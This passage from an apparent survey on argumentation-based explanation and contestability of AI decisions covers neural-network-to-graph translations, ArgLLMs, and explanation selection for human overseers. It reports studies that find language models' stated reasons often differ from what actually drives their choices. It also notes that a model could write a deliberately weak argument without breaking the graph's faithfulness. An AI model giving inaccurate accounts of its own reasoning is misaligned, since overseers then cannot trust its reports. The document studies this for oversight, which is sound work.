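1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = ln(b / (1 − b)) + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ.

Here s₁, …, sₙ are the strengths of the arguments that attack or support it, and w₁, …, wₙ are the weights of their arrows. The logarithm equals the neuron's bias, so the base score is the neuron's activation when it receives no input.

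Suppose a network with two inputs and one output scores loan applications. Income has a weight of 4, missed payments have a weight of −5, and the output's bias is −1. In the corresponding argument graph, "approve" has a base score of 1/(1 + e) = 0.27, income supports it, and missed payments attack it. For an applicant with an income of 0.9 and missed payments of 0.4, on scales from 0 to 1, the weighted sum plus the bias is 3.6 − 2 − 1 = 0.6, which gives "approve" a strength of 0.65. Without the attack its strength would be 0.93, and without the support it would be 0.05. The explanation is exact because the network and the graph perform the same arithmetic.

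The formula also works well as a semantics. Each attacker and supporter adds its own term, so all of them count, which is not always true under DF-QuAD. Potyka checked the formula against 14 properties that researchers want it to have and found one flaw, which is that an argument's strength can never change if its base score is exactly 0 or 1.

But the overseer understands the loan example because it has only three arguments, all named. A network with 30 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output has 3,000 + 10,000 + 100 = 13,100 attacks and supports. Training gives no stated meaning to the neurons in the hidden layers, which lie between the inputs and the output. The overseer could verify that hidden argument 57 attacks hidden argument 112 with a weight of −0.3, but she could not say whether it should, because neither argument has a claim that anyone could dispute. Potyka acknowledges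 that such networks remain hard to understand because of their size and density.

He sees more promise in starting with the graph. A designer can draw a small graph of meaningful arguments, translate it into a network, and let the usual training algorithm set the base scores and weights. The result is still exact, and an overseer can read it, though she would have to accept numbers learned from data.

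### Reasons learned from past decisions

Alcaraz developed an algorithm, ARIA, so that designers would not have to write every exception in π-NoCCHIO by hand. It learns a graph from examples of decisions. Each argument represents one possible value of one attribute, such as "safety = high", except for a target argument, which represents the decision. To classify a case, the program removes the arguments that don't match the facts, as AJAR's judges do, and checks whether the target is in the grounded extension.

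The search for attacks starts from the target alone and proceeds in small steps:

1. From the current graph, the program generates every neighbouring graph, which differs by one attack. Each new attack must connect to the target through other attacks. The program rules out self-attacks, mutual attacks, and attacks between two values of the same attribute.
2. It gives each graph a cost, which is the number of training examples it classifies wrongly plus the number of attacks divided by the square of the number of possible arguments. The added fraction is always below 1, so a more accurate graph always wins, and between equally accurate graphs the one with fewer attacks wins.
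3. It continues from the cheapest graph it has not yet explored, and drops any line of search in which a new attack did not affect the predictions.

Alcaraz compared ARIA with a support vector machine, a standard classifier that learns a boundary between classes. Both learned from 70% of each dataset. The table shows their accuracy on the remaining 30%, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Cases | Support vector machine | ARIA |
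|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional votes | 435 | 95.6% | 95.7% |
| Breast cancer | 699 | 95.1% | 94.4% |
| Heart disease | 303 | 57.8% | 79.3% |
| Iris flowers | 150 | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| Wine | 178 | 99.1% | 91.7% |
| Thyroid disease | 383 | 93.5% | 94.3% |

ARIA has a higher average accuracy than the support vector machine, 91.5% against 89.5%, but only because of the heart disease dataset. On the other five datasets, the support vector machine leads by two percentage points on average. That is a modest loss of accuracy for a readable graph, at least on datasets this small. These figures measure how often the graph matched the recorded answers, not how often it would agree with another model that an overseer wanted to understand.

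One of Alcaraz's explanations concerns the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose whom a self-driving car should spare. The car can save either two people who were crossing legally or five who were crossing illegally. A graph learned from 200 choices ranks saving the two higher. The explanation consists of two accepted arguments: those spared were crossing legally, and the number of children is the same in both outcomes. So the number of lives saved did not determine the result, but a difference in the number of children might have.

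A variant of ARIA that also uses supports learned a different graph from the same data. It reached the same verdict but gave the legal crossing as the only reason, and nothing in its graph can override legality. Both graphs were 98.4% accurate on the same test cases, so an overseer can't use accuracy to choose between them. The graphs differ on whether children matter when the people spared crossed legally, which an overseer might want to know. A graph learned this way can show that a decision fits a pattern in earlier decisions, but other patterns might fit equally well.

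Case-based argumentation uses earlier decisions directly instead of a pattern. Suppose a bank approved an applicant who earned 30,000 and had missed two payments. A new applicant earns 35,000 and has missed one. Her case is stronger on both points, so the earlier approval supports approving her a fortiori. If she has spent less time in her job than the earlier applicant had, an argument based on that difference can attack the comparison, and another can defend it on the grounds that her higher income compensates. Researchers in AI and law developed exchanges of this kind to model reasoning from precedent, and Henry Prakken and Rosa Ratsma applied them to the outputs of trained classifiers.

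An overseer can assess such an argument without knowing how the model works, but for the same reason the argument doesn't explain the model. If a second model approved the applicant because of her postcode, the precedent would support that decision equally well. Someone also has to decide in advance which way each feature counts, and if the earlier decisions were unfair, citing them as precedents passes on the unfairness.

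### Selecting from a trained network

Explaining what a trained network did requires examining its internals and omitting most of them from the explanation. Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues do this in three steps in *Deep Argumentative Explanations* (2020). They choose some neurons, or groups of neurons, to serve as arguments. They then decide which arguments attack or support which, and how strongly. Finally, they choose which arguments to show and how to present them.

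One of Albini and colleagues' networks sorts news articles by topic. It reads up to 150 words and passes them through 20 filters, which are groups of connections that respond to short phrases. They made each word, each filter and the chosen topic an argument. They found the attacks and supports using layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a network and divides the output among the neurons that contributed to it. Positive shares became supports, negative shares became attacks, and the size of the share gave the argument's strength.

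For an article that the network labelled "Business", the graph contained 73 arguments. Users would see only the three strongest filters on each side, each shown as a word cloud of the phrases that activate it most in the training data. They could click a filter to see which words in the article supported or attacked it. The word clouds give hidden neurons a readable meaning, but they summarize other articles, so an overseer has to trust that the filter responded to the same thing in this one.

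Albini and colleagues also proposed a test of faithfulness called deep-fidelity, under which explanations should be similar when a network processes two similar inputs in a similar way. They paired each input with a slightly altered version, for example by translating a text into French and back. Even when the inputs and outputs were similar, hidden activations differed by 19% to 41% on average, depending on the network. This is good evidence that comparing inputs and outputs is not enough to tell whether the network processed both inputs similarly. When they kept only the pairs whose activations were also similar, the difference between the strengths of the hidden arguments fell by 32% to 56%.

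The test checks only that explanations vary with the network's inner workings, so incorrect explanations can easily pass. In the news classifier, for example, an argument's strength is the size of its share, ignoring the sign. If a programming error swapped every attack with every support, the strengths and the test result would stay the same, but the overseer would take each reason for a conclusion as a reason against it, and vice versa.

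A more direct approach is to change one part of a system and see what happens. *Explaining Causal Models with Argumentation* (Rago, Baroni and Toni, 2022) defines attacks and supports this way for causal models, which are sets of variables linked by equations. One variable supports another if raising the first never lowers the second, lowering the first never raises the second, and at least one such change affects the second. In the paper's example, a group judges a pizzeria to be authentically Italian if the menu spells "margherita" correctly and offers no pineapple.

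Suppose the menu has both a spelling mistake and pineapple. Fixing only one of these does not change the judgement, so the graph contains no arrow from either fact to the judgement. Rago and colleagues accept that their definition does not cover effects that need several changes at once. This matters for oversight because many refusals have more than one sufficient reason. If a bank turns down an applicant for both low income and missed payments, and either would have been enough, a graph built this way shows neither reason.

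### Merging similar neurons

*SpArX* (Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, 2023) builds on Potyka's exact translation to produce a smaller graph. It groups the neurons in each hidden layer that have similar activations across a dataset, and merges each group into a single neuron. The merged neuron's bias and incoming weights are averages over the group, and its outgoing weights are sums. It then translates the smaller network into a weighted graph.

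Suppose two neurons have activations of 0.7 and 0.5, and their connections to the output have weights of 1.5 and −0.5. Together they contribute 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.8. If they are merged into one neuron with an activation of 0.6 and an outgoing weight of 1, the contribution falls to 0.6, which changes the output slightly. The overseer also sees only one support in the graph, although the original network had a support and an attack.

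Ayoobi and colleagues measure both kinds of loss. Input-output unfaithfulness is the sum of the squared differences between the outputs of the original and the smaller network. Structural unfaithfulness is the sum of the squared differences between each hidden neuron's activation and the activation of the group it joined. In the example, this is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. They include the second measure because an explanation can match a network's outputs without matching how the network computes them. To explain a single decision, they give more weight to data points close to that case.

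Errors build up from layer to layer in a deep network, so Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, compress one layer at a time and recompute the activations before grouping the next layer. They tested this on 569 breast tumour samples, using a network with 20 hidden layers of 100 neurons. Input-output unfaithfulness (mismatch with the network's answers) fell by about a fifth, from 0.0131 with the original method to 0.0104. Structural unfaithfulness (mismatch with the network's workings) fell by only 6%, from 0.4342 to 0.4084.

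Depth also makes the compressed graph hard to read. Kim and Lee measure its complexity by multiplying the numbers of groups in the hidden layers, which gives the number of routes through them. If compression left ten groups in each of 20 hidden layers, there would still be 10²⁰ routes.

In *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*, Peacock, Mansi and colleagues (2025) tested whether compression preserves the most important reasons. They scored each argument and each arrow by its influence on the output, averaged the scores within each group, and compared the ten highest before and after compression. The table shows how many of the ten stayed the same.

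| Dataset | Arguments, 20% compression | Arguments, 80% compression | Arrows, 20% compression | Arrows, 80% compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 58% | 73% | 28% | 39% |
| Diabetes | 82% | 59% | 25% | 49% |
| Breast cancer | 78% | 60% | 27% | 28% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 88% | 60% | 31% | 62% |

At 90% compression, about half of the top ten arguments survived on every dataset except Iris, where three quarters did. Fewer of the top ten arrows (attacks and supports) survived, and even mild compression displaced most of them. Some of the higher figures at 80% are probably due to the shrinking graph, because ten arrows are a larger share of a smaller graph. Losing arrows is a more serious problem for an overseer than losing arguments, since an overseer who accepts the facts but not the conclusion would naturally dispute an attack or support.

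She might instead ask which weights would have to change for the network to give a different answer. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for computing this by adjusting the weights step by step until the conclusion reaches a chosen strength. Peacock and colleagues tried to shorten the computation by finding the new weights on the compressed graph and dividing each one equally among the original connections it represented.

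The transferred weights produced the desired output in the original network in 2% to 21% of cases, though they usually moved the output in the right direction. They were more useful as a starting point for the full search. At 90% compression, they cut the average search time on larger networks by 43% to 87%. A correction that works on the readable graph will therefore usually fail on the network that makes the decisions. Even a correction that works there also affects other people's cases, because the network uses the same weights for all of them.

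### How large a model?

Ayoobi and colleagues compressed networks of up to five hidden layers with 500 neurons each. Kim and Lee reached 20 layers of 500, or 10,000 hidden neurons and about 4.8 million weights. That is a large network for 569 tumour samples, so the experiment is better evidence about the compression method than about tasks that need a network of that size. Yin and colleagues' largest network-like graph was smaller, with layers of 8, 32, 16, 8 and 1, and about 900 arrows if every argument connects to all those in the next layer. To score individual arrows, Peacock and colleagues used hidden layers of at most ten neurons, because the computation becomes too slow on larger ones.

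Albini and colleagues applied their method to a much deeper model, VGG16, which sorts images into 1,000 classes. They managed this by using only the pixels, the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer, and the winning class as arguments. They also left out attacks. An overseer could see which filters supported the label "dog" and which parts of the image activated them, but the graph skips the layers in between, where most of the processing takes place.

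These sizes are typical of the field. In a 2024 survey, *Argumentation and Machine Learning*, Rago, Čyras and colleagues found that most work combining the two used simple models and small, basic datasets, and that the neural networks were usually shallow. They also criticized the shortage of software and user studies. Language models are far larger than any of these networks, but they can also be asked to write their arguments in words. This avoids the problem of naming neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that the words describe the model's own computation.

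## Can language models write the arguments while a formal rule gives the verdict?

When a language model writes out its reasons, its answer need not follow from them. Argumentative language models (ArgLLMs) address this by having the model write and score the arguments while a fixed formula computes the verdict. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and tested it on claims that are either true or false.

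### From a claim to a verdict

The basic version has three steps:

1. The model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it. It can decline if it finds no convincing argument for a side.
2. The model rates each argument from 0% to 100%, considering both whether the argument is true and how well it supports or refutes the claim. The rating becomes the argument's base score.
3. A program applies the DF-QuAD formula to the scores. If the claim's final strength is above 0.5, the verdict is "true", and otherwise it is "false".

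A larger version adds an argument for and against each of the first two, which makes seven nodes including the claim.

The claim also needs a base score. The designer can set it to a neutral 0.5 or prompt the model for its confidence in the claim, and this choice matters a great deal.

One test claim was that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The language model Mixtral scored the supporting argument, that the works were controversial, at 0.85 and the opposing argument, that precise historical records are lacking, at 0.70. If the claim started at a neutral 0.5, its final strength would be 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.575. The published result is 0.75, which implies that the model's own base score for the claim was about 0.71. The verdict is "true" with either starting score, although Mixtral answered "false" when asked directly.

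The two arguments added only 0.04, so nearly all of the 0.75 comes from the model's initial opinion of the claim. The graph contains no reasons for that opinion.

### How accurate are the verdicts?

Freedman and colleagues used three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. They tested seven models: Mistral 7B, Mixtral, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. They compared ArgLLMs with direct answers, confidence scores, and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering. The table shows their results averaged over the seven models.

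| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 72% | 66% | 60% |
| Model's confidence in the claim | 72% | 65% | 59% |
| Chain of thought | 74% | 68% | 62% |
| ArgLLM, neutral start, two arguments | 67% | 60% | 55% |
| ArgLLM, neutral start, six arguments | 67% | 61% | 56% |
| ArgLLM, model's own start, two arguments | 74% | 66% | 58% |
| ArgLLM, model's own start, six arguments | 73% | 65% | 58% |

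An ArgLLM that starts from the model's own confidence score is about as accurate as a direct answer, with a small loss on the medical claims. But it is also about as accurate as the confidence score alone, so the arguments add little accuracy. When the verdict depends only on the arguments, accuracy falls five to seven points below that of direct answers. An overseer can therefore have arguments to inspect and dispute with little loss of accuracy, but only if she accepts a starting score that she can't inspect.

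The pattern held with a stronger model. On the medical claims, GPT-4o scored 85% with direct answers, 83% as an ArgLLM with its own starting score, and 74% as an ArgLLM with a neutral starting score.

These models are now old, but a test with a much newer one was even less favourable to ArgLLMs. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on six collections of debates. The model had to judge, for example, whether a Supreme Court petitioner won or whether a reply changed a forum user's mind. It was right 74.4% of the time when it answered directly, 65.7% with the smaller ArgLLM graph and 64.6% with the larger one.

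Part of the trouble may be that an ArgLLM invents its own arguments even though the debate already contains some. Han and colleagues designed a variant that writes each argument from the viewpoint of an actual speaker. It takes the claim's base score from a separate decision model, which only returns scores for given answers. This variant reached 78.4% accuracy, but the decision model alone reached 77.0%, so here too most of the accuracy came from a score produced without arguments.

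ArgLLMs use language models without further training. The trained successor described earlier, also by Freedman and colleagues, improved mainly by learning better base scores, which fits the same pattern.

### What does "faithful" cover?

An ArgLLM's graph is a faithful explanation of its verdict because the program computes the verdict from the graph alone, so an overseer with a calculator can reproduce it from the scores. Chain-of-thought prompting doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, because the model generates its final answer the same way it generates the text before it.

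The guarantee covers only what happens after the model has finished writing, so the graph does not show why Mixtral generated the argument about controversy or rated it 0.85. If a model wrote a deliberately weak argument for one side, the graph would still be a faithful account of the verdict. The model's output is also partly random, so a second run on the same claim can produce different arguments and a different verdict, and the graphs from both runs would be faithful.

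An overseer should not read the final strength as a probability either. DF-QuAD does not calculate probabilities, so a strength of 0.75 does not mean that three in four such claims are true. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which uses weighted graphs to review AI-written descriptions of data, makes the same point about the strengths it calculates. Under its formula, an argument that nothing supports or attacks ends with a strength between 0.50 and 0.73, even if its base score was 0. Strengths calculated under different semantics are therefore not comparable.

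### Contesting a verdict

An overseer can contest an ArgLLM's verdict by changing a base score or adding an argument. In one example from Freedman and colleagues, Mixtral rejected a true claim because of an opposing argument it had rated 0.9. If a user notices the fallacy in that argument and cuts its score to 0.5, the verdict changes to "true".

Two formal properties ensure that such changes never affect the claim in the wrong direction. Both treat an argument as pro if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and as con if the number is odd. An argument that attacks an attacker of the claim is therefore pro.

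- **Base score contestability:** raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and raising that of a con argument never increases it.
- **Argument relation contestability:** adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and adding a con argument never increases it.

DF-QuAD has both properties. Each argument in an ArgLLM's graph has exactly one path to the claim, so it is clearly either for or against the claim. If an argument had several paths to the claim, it could help by one and hurt by another, and the guarantee would not apply.

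The word "never" allows for a change that has no effect, which can happen under DF-QuAD when another argument already has a strength of 1. An alternative called quadratic energy satisfies stricter versions of both properties. It subtracts the sum of the attackers' strengths from the sum of the supporters' to get E. The claim's strength then moves a fraction E²/(1 + E²) of the way from its base score to 1 if E is positive, or to 0 if E is negative. A small difference between the two sides therefore has very little effect. For the Kepler claim with a neutral start, E is 0.15 and the strength is 0.511, compared with 0.575 under DF-QuAD.

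Neither version guarantees that a change is large enough to reverse the verdict. Suppose an overseer objects that a book can be controversial without anyone banning it, and cuts the supporting argument about Kepler from 0.85 to 0.5. If the claim starts at a neutral 0.5, it falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the verdict becomes "false". If it starts at the model's own base score of 0.71, it falls only to 0.57, and the verdict stays "true". To reverse it, she would also have to lower the claim's base score, which comes with no argument she could dispute. The properties also hold for unjustified edits, so they don't protect her from her own mistakes.

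Dejl, Gorur and Toni (2026), in *ArgLLM-App*, turned the method into a website. Users can change an argument's score with a slider, add supporters or attackers, or describe new information in a chat window for the system to turn into arguments. They can also upload documents for the model to draw on. The site runs only on OpenAI's models. It limits generated graphs to two layers of arguments to avoid overloading users, but it allows up to four supporters and four attackers for each argument, so a full graph has 1 + 8 + 64 = 73 nodes.

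The formula also works less well on wide graphs, where many arguments bear on one claim. Suppose a claim has a neutral base score of 0.5, four supporters of strength 0.7 and four attackers of strength 0.6. DF-QuAD combines them into a support of 0.992 and an attack of 0.974, which gives the claim a final score of 0.509. With one argument of each strength, the score would be 0.55. If the overseer deletes one of the four supporters, the score drops to 0.499 and the verdict flips, although the score has changed by only 0.01. She could see that the case is close from the final score, but not from a bare "true" or "false".

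In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) propose linking each argument to the passage it came from, so that a user can catch invented evidence. They also ask whether inspecting and correcting an argument graph might take longer than doing the work without one.

### Finding which weights to change

Sometimes an overseer knows which verdict she wants but not which part of the graph to change. The method in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, which Peacock and colleagues tried on compressed networks, works backwards from the desired strength. It changes the weights of the arrows, which here range from 0 to 1, without changing the base scores. Separate weights distinguish an argument that is doubtful in itself, which has a low base score, from one that has little bearing on the conclusion, which has a low weight. An ArgLLM uses a single score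 for both objections.

The program raises each weight slightly and measures how much the conclusion's strength changes. It then adjusts every weight in proportion to its effect, recomputes the strength, and repeats until the strength is within 0.01 of the target.

Some target strengths cannot be reached by changing the weights. For a graph without cycles, the method can compute the highest and lowest strengths that any choice of weights could produce, and every value between them is possible. In the paper's example, a film has a computed rating of 0.827, and a user would prefer 0.3. Good acting and good themes support the rating, and weak writing attacks it, but all three have low strengths. Setting the weight for acting to zero lowers the rating only to 0.802. Even with both supports removed and the attack at full weight, the published figures imply a rating of at least 0.77. To get near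 0.3, the user would have to contest the film's base score.

In the experiments, the program reached its target on every synthetic graph, but each target was the midpoint of the reachable range, so a solution always existed. The search took less than 1.5 seconds on average for sparse graphs of up to 100 arguments, and about 12 seconds for the densest ones.

This tool is useful for finding where a graph is sensitive, but using it for oversight requires care. The program can find weights that produce almost any reachable conclusion, and it changes many weights at once without giving a reason for any change. An overseer who accepts the new weights because they give the answer she wanted has not corrected the reasoning. She would do better to use them to decide which parts of the graph to check.

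### Corrections that carry over to later cases

When a user corrects an ArgLLM's graph for one claim, the correction applies only to that claim, and the model can repeat its mistake on the next one. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) describe ArgEval, a system that keeps one reusable graph for each possible decision. They tested it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

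A language model first reads clinical guidelines, lists the treatments and writes arguments for and against each. It attaches a condition to every argument, such as a limit on the patient's general fitness. For a new patient, the model only extracts the relevant facts from the case description. A program then removes the arguments whose conditions are false, as AJAR's judges do, and computes each treatment's strength with DF-QuAD. Because the arguments stay in a shared graph, changing one affects every later patient who meets its condition.

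The test used 360 short patient descriptions and nine treatments, giving 3,240 recommendations to check. An oncologist helped write the rules that produced the correct answers. A strength counted as correct if it was at least 0.5 for a recommended treatment, at most 0.5 for one that was not recommended, or from 0.25 to 0.75 for one in between. The table shows the range of results across each method's settings for two openly available models.

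| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Model asked directly | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| ArgLLM, extended to several treatments | 84.3–86.8% | 82.2–86.2% |
| ArgEval | 44.3–84.9% | 62.8–88.2% |

With its best settings, ArgEval matches the other methods while generating less than half as much text as prompting the model directly, because it processes the guidelines only once. But its results vary widely with the settings, since a flaw in a shared graph affects every patient. The versions in which the model set the base score of the treatment itself did worst with both models. The same choice raised accuracy in the ArgLLM experiments, but there the model rated the specific claim being decided, while ArgEval's model rates a treatment before it receives any information about the patient.

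Dejl and colleagues then used one patient's case to correct two mistakes in a version that had scored 80.1%. The system ranked a strong course of radiotherapy too high because arguments about the patient's fitness outweighed arguments about old age. The researchers lowered the scores of the supporting arguments and raised those of the attacking ones until the treatment's score fell just below 0.5. The system also recommended surgery for a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. The graph already contained the right objection, but the model had not identified it as applicable, so the researchers rewrote the descriptions of two facts the model had to extract.

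These changes raised the score on the full set from 80.1% to 87.8%, about 250 more correct recommendations out of 3,240. ArgEval then performed about as well as the model asked directly, with three more correct recommendations.

The result is promising, but the test favoured the method. The patient descriptions combine a few values of five properties, so a third of the patients have a tumour in the thalamus and a correction for one helps many others. Real patients differ in more ways. The researchers also made the corrections themselves, knowing the right answers. A wrong correction would spread as far as a right one, and the contestability properties would not prevent that. They also don't cover the rewritten descriptions, because no theorem predicts how a language model will respond to new wording.

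### Could the model apply the rule itself?

If a language model could weigh attacks and supports as a formal semantics does, it could read a debate and give the verdict without a separate program. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, tested how closely models' judgements match those of QuAD, the semantics from which DF-QuAD developed.

They took debates for which people had already drawn the graphs, removed the arrows and presented the arguments as a numbered dialogue. Nineteen debates came from DebatePedia, an online collection of arguments, and three from the acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*. Each model ranked the arguments by strength. Every argument had a base score of 0.5, so the correct ranking depended only on the attacks and supports. They scored the models' rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for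 unrelated ones.

With a plain instruction, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B had an average correlation of only 0.11 on both sources. With three worked examples that spelled out the reasoning, they reached 0.46 on DebatePedia and 0.35 on the play. They did better on short debates than on long ones. An overseer would not want a verdict to depend on the order of the arguments, but when Sanayei and colleagues reordered them without changing the graph, Llama 3's correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play.

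A larger version of Llama did better. DeepSeek R1, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning, did worse than all four on DebatePedia, partly because its answers often didn't follow the required format.

The test requires a model to work out the arrows before it can weigh them, and the models often failed at the first step. Even with worked examples, their reconstructed graphs scored about 0.7 on DebatePedia and 0.6 on the play, on a scale where 1 means every arrow is right. Also, the plain instruction asked for a ranking by logical strength as well as by attacks and supports, so a model might reasonably have ranked a sound argument highly even if many people attacked it.

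*ArgGYM* avoids much of this ambiguity by stating the premises, rules and preferences explicitly, and it tests newer models. Its 1,440 problems include working out which claims stand, predicting what changes after new information, and adding an argument that reverses a result. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fully solved 45.0% of the problems, compared with 39.2% for Qwen3.8 27B and 29.0% for GPT-OSS 120B. DeepSeek's rate fell from 57.5% on the simplest third of the problems to 35.0% on the most complex. Many of these tasks are harder than computing a verdict from a finished graph, but a program can do that computation exactly in a fraction of a second, so there is little reason to use a language model for it.

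### Do models know why they choose?

Base scores are a model's reports about what matters. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) examined whether such reports match what drives a model's choices.

The study tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning. The models chose between pairs of options that differed on four attributes, each rated low, medium or high, and named the attribute that mattered most. Neither option in a pair was better on all four attributes. In one theme the options were drugs, described by efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The other themes were policies and software.

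To infer the real grounds for each model's choices, they fitted a simple formula to its choices on 400 problems and tested it on 100 others. The formula multiplies the difference between the options on each attribute by that attribute's weight, counting low as −1, medium as 0 and high as 1, and adds up the results. Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1 for safety and 0.5 for adherence. Drug A has high efficacy, low safety and medium adherence, while drug B has medium efficacy, high safety and high adherence, and the two are equally durable. Efficacy favours A by 1.5, while safety favours B by 2 and adherence favours B by 0.5. The formula therefore predicts B by 2.5 to 1.5, mainly because of safety. If the model chooses B but gives adherence as its reason, its stated reason differs from the inferred one.

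A second method was based partly on ArgLLMs. In a fresh conversation, the same model scored how decisive each attribute was, from 0 to 1. A program counted each score towards the option that was better on that attribute, then added up each option's scores. This method used no written arguments and replaced DF-QuAD with a plain sum, so it tests the idea of scoring reasons separately, not the whole ArgLLM method.

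| Compared with the fitted formula | Same choice | Same main attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 80.4% | 61.0% |
| Score-based judge | 76.7% | 61.3% |

The models' choices were thus fairly regular, but the reasons they gave often differed from the inferred ones. Asking for separate scores did not help. The judge was more consistent than the model when the researchers repeated a problem or reordered its attributes and options, but its choices matched the formula's predictions less well than the model's did, so consistent scores may still be inaccurate.

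The 61% figure probably understates how well the models did. The inferred attribute is the one behind the choice the formula predicted, and the formula predicted the wrong choice about a fifth of the time. In those cases, the model chose the other option and could hardly name the same attribute. Without them, agreement could be as high as 76%. Disagreement also fell to 11% where one attribute clearly dominated. However, at most three attributes can favour the chosen option, so guessing would often produce a match.

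Freedman and Toni ran a more direct test that avoids these problems. They took 314 cases in which the attribute the model gave as its reason differed from the one the formula inferred for its choice. Deleting the inferred attribute from the problem changed the model's choice 59% of the time, and deleting the stated one changed it 36% of the time. This suggests that the stated reasons had some influence, but less than the inferred ones.

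Stronger models' stated reasons may be more accurate. GPT-5-mini's stated attribute matched the inferred one more often than GPT-5-nano's in every theme. Extended reasoning improved the match rate for both models and for Qwen, with GPT-5-mini reaching 85% on policies, but lowered it for Ministral. The study did not include any larger models.

For an overseer, it matters whether the model or the formula makes the decision. If a model decides and then supplies scores, the graph built from them may rank the wrong reason highest. In an ArgLLM, the scores determine the verdict, so they are its actual grounds even if the same model would have chosen differently on its own. Freedman and Toni therefore suggest that such a judge is more useful as a stable structure that people can contest than as a way to learn a model's priorities.

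## Which arguments should an overseer see, and do people judge them well?

An overseer can dispute a reason only if she can find it, and a full graph from a system such as ArgLLM-App can have 73 nodes. In *Good Explanations for Formal Argumentation*, Borg and Bex (2020) call an extension a global explanation because it lists every accepted argument in the graph. A lay user usually wants a local explanation, which covers only the argument she asked about. All local explanations omit something, but what they omit depends on the method.

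### Short answers from accept-or-reject graphs

Fan and Toni (2015), in *On Computing Explanations in Argumentation*, give the example of choosing a place to stay in London:

- A: Choose the student accommodation at Imperial College.
- B: Why not the John Howard Hotel?
- C: Why not the Ritz?
- D: The John Howard is not quiet.
- E: Neither hotel is cheap.
- F: The Ritz is fully booked.
- G: London has good public transport.

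B and C attack A. D attacks B, F attacks C, and E attacks both B and C. The grounded extension is {A, D, E, F, G}. It includes G, which is true but irrelevant to the choice.

Fan and Toni exclude such arguments by requiring every part of an explanation to defend its topic. An argument defends the topic if it is the topic itself, if it attacks one of the topic's attackers, or if it defends another defender. A set is related admissible if it is admissible and all its members defend the same argument in the set. A has five explanations of this kind. The shortest is {A, E}: choose the student accommodation because neither hotel is cheap. {A, D, F} is longer, but in both sets every argument is needed to defend A. The largest is {A, D, E, F}.

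A program can find these sets by simulating a dispute. A proponent presents A, an opponent raises every attack on it, and the proponent answers each attack with one counterattack. This repeats until the opponent has no attacks left. Here the proponent can answer B with D or E, and C with E or F, so there are four possible disputes. Using E both times gives the shortest explanation.

The shortest explanation can mislead an overseer who wants to challenge the decision. If she deletes E after finding that both hotels have cheap rooms, A still stands because D and F defend it. To reverse the decision, she has to delete E and either D or F. A display that starts with {A, E} therefore needs to let her see the other defenders before she contests anything.

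Fan and Toni's definition gives no explanation for a rejected argument such as B, which belongs to no admissible set. *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (Borg and Bex, 2020) covers both accepted and rejected arguments. For an accepted argument, its procedure collects the members of the extension that defend the argument, directly or through other defenders. For a rejected argument, it collects the direct and indirect attackers that no member of the extension attacks.

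| Argument | Status | How the procedure works | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | accepted | B and C attack A; D and E answer B; E and F answer C | {D, E, F} |
| B | rejected | D and E attack B; nothing attacks either of them | {D, E} |

Borg and Bex also ask which arguments are sufficient for a result and which are necessary. In this graph, E is sufficient to defend A, but no single defender is necessary.

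Mutual attacks make the answer less definite. In another of their examples, seven arguments include two pairs that attack each other. One argument belongs to three of the four preferred extensions, with a different explanation in each. The grounded extension is empty, so grounded semantics leaves the same argument undecided. The procedure then lists the same three undefeated attackers that it lists for the preferred extension that rejects the argument. An overseer who saw only this list couldn't tell whether the argument was undecided or rejected, so she also needs to see its label.

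### How much does each argument contribute?

In a weighted graph, every argument with a path to the conclusion may affect its strength, so a short explanation has to select the most important ones. Kampik, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, compare several ways of measuring importance. Their simplest example has three arguments, which could concern the building on the shared grid:

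- a: The building's consumption is acceptable.
- b: It used more than the average. This attacks a.
- c: A second meter confirms the reading. This supports b.

Each has a base score of 0.5. Under DF-QuAD, c raises b to 0.75, and b lowers a from 0.5 to 0.125. Three measures divide the responsibility for this fall differently:

- **Removal** deletes an argument and records the difference. Without b, a would have a strength of 0.5, so b contributes 0.125 − 0.5 = −0.375. Without c, a would have a strength of 0.25, so c contributes −0.125.
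- **The gradient** is the rate at which the conclusion changes when an argument's base score changes very slightly. Write b and c for the two base scores. The strength of a is then 0.5 × (1 − b) × (1 − c), which treats them alike, so both have a gradient of −0.25.
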